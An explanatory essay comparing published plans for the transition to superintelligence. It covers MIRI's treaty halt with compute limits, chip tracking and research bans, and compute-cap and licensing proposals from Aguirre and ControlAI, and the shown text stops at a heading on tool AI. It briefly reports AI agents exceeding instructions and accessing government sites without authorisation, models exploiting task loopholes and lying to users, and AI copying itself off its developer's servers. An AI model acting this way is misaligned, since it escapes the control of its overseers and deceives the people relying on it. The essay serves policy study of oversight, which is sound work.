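# Published plans for the transition to superintelligence: what they propose, what they assume and where they could fail

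## What a transition plan is and what it has to answer

In AI policy, a transition plan is a published proposal for getting from present AI systems to a world that either has safe superintelligent AI or has reliably decided not to build it. AI companies, academic researchers and think tanks have been writing such plans since 2023. The plans differ widely, including on whether superintelligence is worth having at all, but they start from the same situation, in which several companies are openly trying to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive work and many experts think the attempt could go very badly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, cites two public statements. Hundreds of prominent figures signed the first,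 in 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tens of thousands of people signed the second, in late 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

People mean different things by "badly". Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, he ranked his concerns: losing control of the AI, then concentration of power, then a third world war, then jobs, then terrorists with bioweapons. Others would order the list differently, which affects how they judge the plans. For example, a halt designed to prevent loss of control will look like overkill to someone who mostly worries about jobs.

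### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify, but one that also did better chemistry than the best chemists and wrote better software than the best engineers would be closer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, such as a system that could do nearly any job a person does remotely at a computer.

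Kokotajlo calls AGI a deliberately vague term. Some people already apply it to Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, while others object that there is still too much Fable cannot do. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI progress before anyone has AGI that could automate AI research, but if a treaty used "AGI" as its legal trigger, the signatories would begin by arguing over whether someone had already built it.

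Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An example of misalignment came in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions. Among other things, the agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

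Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. An early form exists at Anthropic and OpenAI, where AI models write much of the code. In the complete form, AI systems would also choose the experiments, run them, interpret the results and train their own successors, with no human researchers involved.

People often confuse timelines with takeoff. Timelines are estimates of when a given level of capability will arrive. Thomas Larsen, the lead author of the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, had a median estimate of 2030 for superintelligence when the group published it in July 2026. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *AI 2027*, the same group's 2025 forecast, describes a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in one year (Lifland and Kokotajlo,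 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he would like the same stretch to take perhaps a decade. Short timelines leave little time to prepare before takeoff, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to react once it has begun, so a plan can cope with one and fail on the other.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Compute appeals to plan writers because it is physical. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count far more easily than they can find an idea.

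Lead time is how long a developer or country can slow down for safety before a rival catches up. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company drew level. Any safety work the pause was meant to allow would have to fit within those six months.

### What makes a plan end-to-end

A plan is end-to-end when it specifies four things. The first is which governments, companies or international bodies have to act. The second is the steps they must take and their order. The third is how the plan will be enforced, including what happens to a party that cheats. The fourth is an endpoint, which is either a final state (superintelligence exists and people are safe, or nobody can build it) or an exit condition, meaning what must be true before a halt, cap or slowdown may be lifted.

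Most AI policy proposals are much narrower than this. Imagine a law that requires frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models of their time, to report dangerous test results to a government office. It is clear who has to act, and fines could enforce the rule. Now suppose a developer reports that its new model can do most AI research by itself, and the developer cannot tell whether the model is aligned. The developer has complied fully, but the law includes no step after the report is filed. It does not settle whether the official who reads the report should order a halt, on what authority or for how long, or what to do about a competitor in another country, where the law does not apply. It also does not describe how the transition is supposed to end.

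The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a law of this kind, the fictional AI Transparency Act of 2027. Kokotajlo said it matters, but "it doesn't really change the situation. We're still in a race".

Reporting laws are still worthwhile, because governments could hardly run any of the larger plans without the information these laws produce. But a reporting law is only one component of a plan. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did a lot of the writing for *AI 2027*, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that when a politician proposes a data centre ban or a job retraining programme, readers should ask whether that person has a vision of where all of this ends up. That standard is demanding for a politician with one bill to pass, but it seems fair for anyone who claims to have a plan for superintelligence.

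### Scenario scrutiny

A proposal can have all four parts and still lack substance, because it is easy to write "the parties will verify compliance" without explaining how. The AI Futures Project has a test for this called scenario scrutiny. The proposer tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal is adopted and the world is better for it, asking at each point what happens next. If the story only works if someone behaves strangely or a problem disappears for no reason, the proposal has a gap.

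*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, works through several cases, including one about liability law. Suppose Congress makes developers strictly liable for harm in 2026, and events then go roughly as in *AI 2027*. A fictional American company is using an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold and does not know whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. Liability may have stopped some risky product releases earlier, but it does not help with this choice.

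A defender of liability could reasonably reply that the real danger is misuse by criminals, in which case courts will still exist to award damages, or that liability is one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies and says the test is most useful for "grand plan" proposals.

Another case is the aim of beating China to AGI. The group borrows a question from the essayist Gwern, who asks what the winner would do next. The winner might have a year of supremacy before a Chinese rival catches up, and could, for example, sabotage the Chinese projects, sell China access, or do nothing and enjoy the growth. Someone can call for winning the race without choosing among these options, but anyone writing a story about it has to decide what the winner does.

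The group also recommends asking whether the world of the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. This test catches treaties that countries keep for no apparent reason, even though a country that would otherwise be racing has strong reason to look for a way out. One reader replied that the idea fails with real leaders, since a personal insult could shift American policy more than any change in the national interest. The post already partly addressed this objection by allowing actors to depart from their interests if the writer makes the reason explicit.

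The best evidence that the test is useful is that it changed its inventors' minds. In an early version of their own scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had AI that could out-code the best humans. The writers then noticed that a robust agreement would depend on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is complying, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to the scenario to develop that technology, and changed their priorities for the present accordingly.

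Passing the test is a minimum. A vivid story feels more probable than it is, and writers get attached to the future they have described, so a good plan should also work in futures its author thinks less likely. The AI Futures Project accepts all of this, but it is hardly neutral, since it set the test and has its own plan to defend. Larsen (2026) observes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly gamed out any rival proposal in nearly as much depth as his group's own. Rival authors often stay abstract on purpose so that their advice fits many possible futures, which is reasonable but makes their plans harder to check.

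### Three questions for every plan

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists timelines, the difficulty of alignment and global cooperation among the factors that shape strategy. Much of the disagreement between plans comes from different answers to how much time there is, how hard alignment is and who has to cooperate with whom.

The plausible answers vary widely. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) considers timelines from about three years to more than thirty until AI can fully replace a human remote worker. In its easiest case for alignment, current techniques keep working up to superintelligence, so a careful developer can succeed. In its hardest case, any system trained by deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, develops power-seeking goals once it becomes superhuman. Its developers can't prevent this, so it makes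 no difference who builds the system.

They then ask which of three broad strategies suits which combination:

- Cooperative development, in which national and international regulation gives trustworthy developers the advantage, does best when timelines are long and alignment is easy.
- Strategic advantage, in which the United States or an alliance takes effective control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position, gains ground when alignment is manageable but there are fewer than five years to go.
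- A global moratorium comes out ahead when alignment is very hard and time is short or moderate. It also looks better when timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is easy, because misuse and conflict between states become harder to contain.

This map is useful, but it rests on a large assumption. Martin and colleagues state openly that they treat all three strategies as possible in principle and the reader as initially indifferent between them. They judge the moratorium the hardest of the three to get adopted. The map therefore helps readers decide which strategy to prefer in a given world, but is much less help in judging whether that strategy is achievable.

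How many parties a transition plan has to cover depends on how long it has to last. A company or country acting alone has only as long as its lead over competitors lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China with no global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. A plan meant to last for decades has to include, or restrain, everyone capable of building frontier AI.

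Whether governments would join a moratorium depends partly on what they believe about alignment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest, contrary to a common objection. The crucial variable in its model is the harm a state expects from losing control of a superintelligence. When that harm outweighs the geopolitical benefit of building one first, states have room for a deal, and more room if the winner's advantage is small or if nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built. A government convinced that alignment is easy therefore has little reason to sign. Whether leaders do fear losing control is an empirical question outside the model, and the paper finds that competition still dominates.

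### The eight plans

Eight plans, or families of plans, cover most of the range between stopping work on superintelligence and building it. Two are already familiar: MIRI's proposed treaty and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which calls its recommended course Plan A.

*Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* both rely on compute caps, which are legal limits on the computing power used to train or run one AI system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wrote the first, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI wrote the second. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. The scientists' roadmaps include *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues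 published in the journal *Science*, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each spread their plans across years of policies, essays and announcements. The latest is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Most of Google DeepMind's thinking is in one long paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

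| Plan or family | Authors | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halt | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | The United States and China lead a global agreement that stops AI advancing until superintelligence can be built safely |
| Compute caps and tool AI | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | October 2024; March 2025 | Governments cap compute, and developers build narrow or passive AI tools instead of superintelligence |
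| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | March 2025 | States deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | The United States and China verify a joint slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
| Scientists' roadmaps | Bengio and colleagues; Singapore Consensus contributors | May 2024; July 2026 | Governments and companies fund safety research and prepare rules that tighten as AI grows more capable |
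| OpenAI's plan | OpenAI | 2023 to November 2026 | Release stronger systems step by step, agree on shared standards, and limit how far superintelligence outstrips people |
| Anthropic's plan | Anthropic | 2023 to 2026 | Build at the frontier, strengthen safeguards as models improve, and push for a slower pace |
| Google DeepMind's plan | Shah and colleagues | April 2025 | Carry out a technical safety programme based on stated assumptions about how AI will develop |

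Some of these plans cover only part of the transition. The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities, and Google DeepMind's paper deals mainly with technical work inside an AI developer, so neither gives a full account of who enforces what or where the transition ends.

The question became urgent in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September it stopped training its most advanced models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If they are right, any plan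 whose first step takes two years to arrange would be too late.

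## MIRI's plan: a global halt enforced by treaty

MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, for decades if necessary, and its Technical Governance Team has drafted an agreement to do this. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement assumes that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues give the reasons. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody understands those weights well enough to explain why the system made a particular choice, predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. The systems are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks.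 A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone on purpose, for example to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't require humans to survive.

Their evidence is that developers have not solved even much easier versions of the problem. Users can still trick frontier models into producing material that the developers tried to block, and the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

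This shows that current training is unreliable, but it doesn't show that extinction is the most likely result. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view of alignment in the paper. They base the policy case on the weaker claim that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A risk that large would justify a great deal, but someone could accept the number and still think that a slower, supervised path would reduce the risk just as well as a halt.

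### The off switch

The same team had earlier proposed a smaller step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI activity everywhere. Governments would build it before deciding to use it. They would need to know where the chips are, who has the authority to order a shutdown, and what to do about an AI system that has copied itself off its developer's servers. The switch could allow for stops of different lengths or stops covering different kinds of AI work, and a first version might cover only the United States.

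A government can want the ability to find and shut down a dangerous project without sharing MIRI's view of alignment. Officials who worry mainly about terrorists with bioweapons would also benefit from it. The hard part is deciding when to order a shutdown, because a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision could be fatal. The report leaves this as an open research question.

MIRI's publications disagree about whether to start by preserving the option to halt. The May 2025 report makes this its main request. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises against steps that merely keep the option open. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

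The May 2025 report also rates a halt against three alternatives: a US government project to reach superintelligence before its rivals, continued light regulation of private developers, and a standoff in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a permanent authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
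|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings come from people who already favour a halt, and they apply to a halt that governments have managed to set up. The difficulty of setting one up appears in a separate list of drawbacks, along with the admission that a halt is "not a complete strategy".

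### Limits on training and chips

The November 2025 agreement is the detailed version of the halt. (The AI Futures Project describes a similar one, Plan S, alongside its Plan A.) The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and all members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. The promise takes practical form in limits on training:

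| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is deliberately low. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin for error. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that algorithms will keep improving until an agreement takes effect.

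Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits, so any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>, so a small unregistered cluster could do only limited training. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the ceiling in under three hours.

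The search therefore starts with the largest sites. Authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take up to two years. This timetable conflicts with the agreement's text, which gives states 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster.

Satellites can spot the big data centres by their size, heat and power lines. Investigators would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians to find smaller ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. That many chips in one place would be easy to notice, but a few hundred in a warehouse might not be.

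Inspectors would then check what the declared chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables can limit a data centre to running existing models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

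New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Restrictions on research

A compute limit would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

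- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, or of otherwise evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

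Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, monitor where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations that do similar research. Whistleblowers and their families would have a right to asylum.

MIRI points to several precedents. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. In the United States, a 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. This law is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it may violate free speech. A 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb might have settled that question, but the government dropped it.

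### Who decides, and what happens to countries that refuse

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. It would oversee the Coalition Technical Body, which would update the definitions, the compute limits and the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on the council unless it admitted them.

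The United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil, which is a serious weakness of this structure. A member that suspects another of hiding a data centre can request a short-notice "challenge inspection", but the council must approve it by consensus. The United States and China would still have their own intelligence services, and the agreement allows a member to act alone against a violation. Enforcement against secret projects in these two countries, the most important ones, could therefore depend on spying and the threat of sabotage.

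The draft treaty that accompanies the book has the same compute limits as the November version and much of the same wording, but it would be governed differently. Its International Superintelligence Agency would carry out inspections itself. A 15-seat council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, would approve challenge inspections by majority vote, so no single country could block one. MIRI notes in its commentary that a more centralised body requires more trust between countries. The November version requires less trust, but one drawback is that it allows a veto.

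Countries that refuse to join either version could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

Leaving the treaty is also hard. A country must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The United States or China seems unlikely to comply if it has decided to leave in order to race.

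### An example: a laboratory in Toronto

Suppose a Canadian laboratory owns 100 H100s and wants to train a new general-purpose language model with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. On those chips, the run would take about five weeks. Under the November agreement, it would go as follows:

1. The laboratory's cluster is over the 16-chip limit, so the chips move to a declared facility. The laboratory still owns them and uses them remotely.
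2. Canada reports the run to the technical body in advance, including all the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff can examine the data under supervision.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse.
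4. During training, the laboratory can make only small changes that the technical body has cleared beforehand. The body can request copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
5. Afterwards the body can test the finished model and use the results to revise the limits for everyone.

Small differences in the project would change the outcome. If the laboratory had invented a more efficient training method, it could not use it, because the method would not be on the list. It might also have to report the invention as restricted research. It could not legally spend the same compute on improving an open model from 2025, because further training of older models is capped at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A specialised medical model might qualify for an exemption. A model that needed only 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would require no permission, and 16 chips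 could train it in under four days.

The book's version is somewhat more lenient toward the laboratory. The laboratory could begin the run if the agency did not reply within 30 days, although the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. The agency would normally keep the details of the run to itself, whereas the November agreement sends them to the US and Chinese governments.

### The path to signature

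Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign the agreement today. They sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test verification methods, and in the fourth, the full agreement takes effect. The fifth stage is for solving alignment and preparing society, and the sixth is for building superintelligence safely.

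MIRI answers the charge that its plan is politically unrealistic by arguing that many policies look impossible until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion makes them possible. That is reasonable, and it is useful to have a draft ready for such a moment. But the stages have no dates, and the agreement gets harder to enforce as AI improves. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption looks weaker now that models write so much of the leading developers' code. If running a model can itself advance AI research, inspectors have to check how people use models as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would be more invasive and might become impossible.

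### When would the halt end?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt: an alignment field that has solved problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They leave the details open. Ending the halt would take consensus in the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block it.

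Critics can fairly say that this is more of a wish list than a test. Researchers could successfully align today's models for years without showing that their methods work on far more capable ones, which nobody would be allowed to build. There is also a case for letting AI advance somewhat further under tight control, because stronger models would be better research assistants and experimental subjects. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI systems might be too weak to solve alignment and that stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. They also argue that leaders can always shorten a halt designed to last decades.

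Imprecise conditions for ending the halt are tolerable if MIRI is right about the danger of stronger models, since people can refine them during the halt. If MIRI is wrong about the danger, the agreement would slow down the research it is meant to allow time for.

### Could anyone enforce a research ban?

The case for feasibility is that frontier AI development depends on few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to this work. Most researchers want legal, respectable jobs, so a ban would deter many of them even if it were imperfectly policed. A large secret project would also need many chips and staff, which intelligence agencies could probably detect.

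The authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed, and that the agreement would fail if an approach needing much less compute succeeded. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the related problem of people spreading forbidden training across many sites.

The boundary of the ban is also vague. Research on how models work internally might help with alignment but also show how to train them more efficiently, and officials would have to decide which matters more. The ban would probably slow AI progress considerably, but a complete stop lasting decades seems unlikely.

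Policing the halt would also give governments new powers over scientists, which could help an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. Their proposed safeguards are narrow legal authority, transparency and joint international control, which would help more in democracies than in countries that already monitor their scientists closely.

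### Could enforcement start a war?

The agreement presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's could therefore be legal grounds for an attack, although the attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression.

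MIRI replies that states that understood the danger would consider attacking a rogue project even without a treaty. It argues that spelling out the rules in a treaty makes the threat of attack more credible and gives everyone peaceful options to try first. That makes sense between members, but a country outside the agreement has not promised not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These precedents don't settle the matter, because neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea is a more worrying comparison. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and they admit that sanctions failed to stop it. The May 2025 report's low rating for the risk of war therefore depends on every nuclear power joining, or at least choosing not to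 race.

### What would people give up?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI, and mean giving up useful capabilities. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow systems. But new general-purpose models would have to stay, possibly for decades, below a size that developers had already passed by 2025.

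Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is and how much a less drastic plan could reduce the risk. If MIRI is right that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, almost any benefit is worth postponing. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has a much harder choice, because some people who are ill today would die waiting for treatments that more capable AI might have found.

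## Compute caps and tool AI: Keep the Future Human and A Narrow Path

Anthony Aguirre and ControlAI also want governments to prevent superintelligence, but they would restrict developers less than MIRI would. Aguirre's cap on training compute, for example, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Aguirre and ControlAI both expect AI to keep changing work and science during the ban, as long as it stays a tool that people control.

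MIRI's case rests mainly on alignment failing. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that many of the dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment. A perfectly obedient AGI could still put most people out of work and concentrate power in the company or government that owned it, and a rival state could attack to stop it from being built. Someone who finds MIRI too pessimistic about alignment could still support Aguirre's plan.

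### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes the letters in AGI to stand for autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks, including new ones) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). By his definition, full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, which is stricter than the usual standard of matching skilled people.

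The danger comes from combining all three properties. A system that can only answer questions needs a person to act on its advice. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. People can outwit a weak general assistant. A system with all three properties can replace people altogether, and they have little control over it.

### The two caps

The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. One limits the total compute behind any model's output to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the other limits how fast a system may run to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Developers would also have to report any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

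When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, its cap on training compute was higher than any existing model had reached and about 50 times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. A government that adopted the cap now would first have to check whether any model already exceeds it.

The speed cap restricts some models much more than others. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second to handle text as fast as a person does, so the cap would let it run at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed. Models that reason at length before answering need far more computation. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 would have needed about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, the full cap, to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as a competent person.

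Aguirre's counting rules would add a large model's compute to the total for any small model trained on its output. Without this rule, a developer could train a huge model, use its output to train a small one that is nearly as good, and count only the small one's compute.

Aguirre admits that a compute cap would have to be quite low to stop AGI as well. His plan relies on liability and licensing to do that.

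### Enforcing the caps through chips

A phone maker can lock a stolen phone remotely because the hardware accepts only approved software. Aguirre wants AI chips to have similar controls. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, and a "governor" would exchange signed messages with it. The governor would be the chip's seller by default, but several parties could share the role. It could do four main things:

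- Find the chip by timing its replies. If a reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres, because light covers only 300 kilometres in that time.
- Restrict which other chips it can connect to, which limits the size of a cluster.
- License a fixed amount of computation at a time. The governor could then switch a model off by refusing to renew the licence.
- Obtain proof of the code, data and compute that went into a training run.

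The strictest checks would apply to clusters capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s. MIRI would start at 16 H100s. Aguirre's threshold can be higher because his compute cap is higher. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while 100,000 H100s would need about four months.

The United States government would move first by asking companies to stop any training run above the cap, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year it would set up a register of large training runs and require chip makers to add the controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if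 developers could offer something like provable safety.

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. But in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), the MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis give hardware-based monitoring and location tracking their lowest grade for readiness. They use that grade for technology that lacks working prototypes or whose important details are unsettled.

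The two assessments are compatible because a phone lock has to stop a thief, while a chip lock might have to stop a government that owns the data centre and can take the chips apart. Until chips can withstand that kind of tampering, an international cap would depend on physical inspections, which Barnett and colleagues consider ready to use. Those inspections would make the scheme more intrusive than Aguirre suggests.

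### Liability and licences

Aguirre would make the developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Everyone responsible for the product would share the liability. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the compute the caps allow. The hope is that most companies would choose one of these routes instead of building full AGI.

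The AI Futures Project objects that liability does little for a company caught in a race, and this objection applies here too. Aguirre partly answers it by letting judges halt dangerous work and by adding licences once a regulator exists. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human give five tiers. A "safety case" is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
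|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
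| 4 | Over either compute cap | Banned | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

Under Tier 3, a developer could legally build AGI if it could prove that it would keep the system under control. Nobody can do that today, so for now the tier would have much the same effect as a ban.

### Sorting three systems

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, is strong in intelligence because it matches or beats experts at its task. It does nothing else and takes no actions of its own, so it belongs in Tier 1, and its developer could train it without asking permission. Aguirre would make exceptions for dangerous subjects, and would probably put an expert virology model in a higher tier even if it were just as narrow and passive.

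A chatbot is harder to classify. Keep the Future Human lists GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert-level, which puts it in Tier 1 as well. A chatbot built on o3 would be in Tier 2 or above, because o3 counts as strong in intelligence. It might be in Tier 3, since a system counts as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without much oversight. It would belong there if a programmer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon by connecting it to a web browser and running it in a loop.

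An autonomous research agent that chooses experiments, writes and runs the code, and decides what to try next is clearly in Tier 3. It would be illegal if its training exceeded 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

The chatbot and the agent could be the same model with different software around it, which matters a lot for whether tool AI can work.

### What tool AI is supposed to deliver

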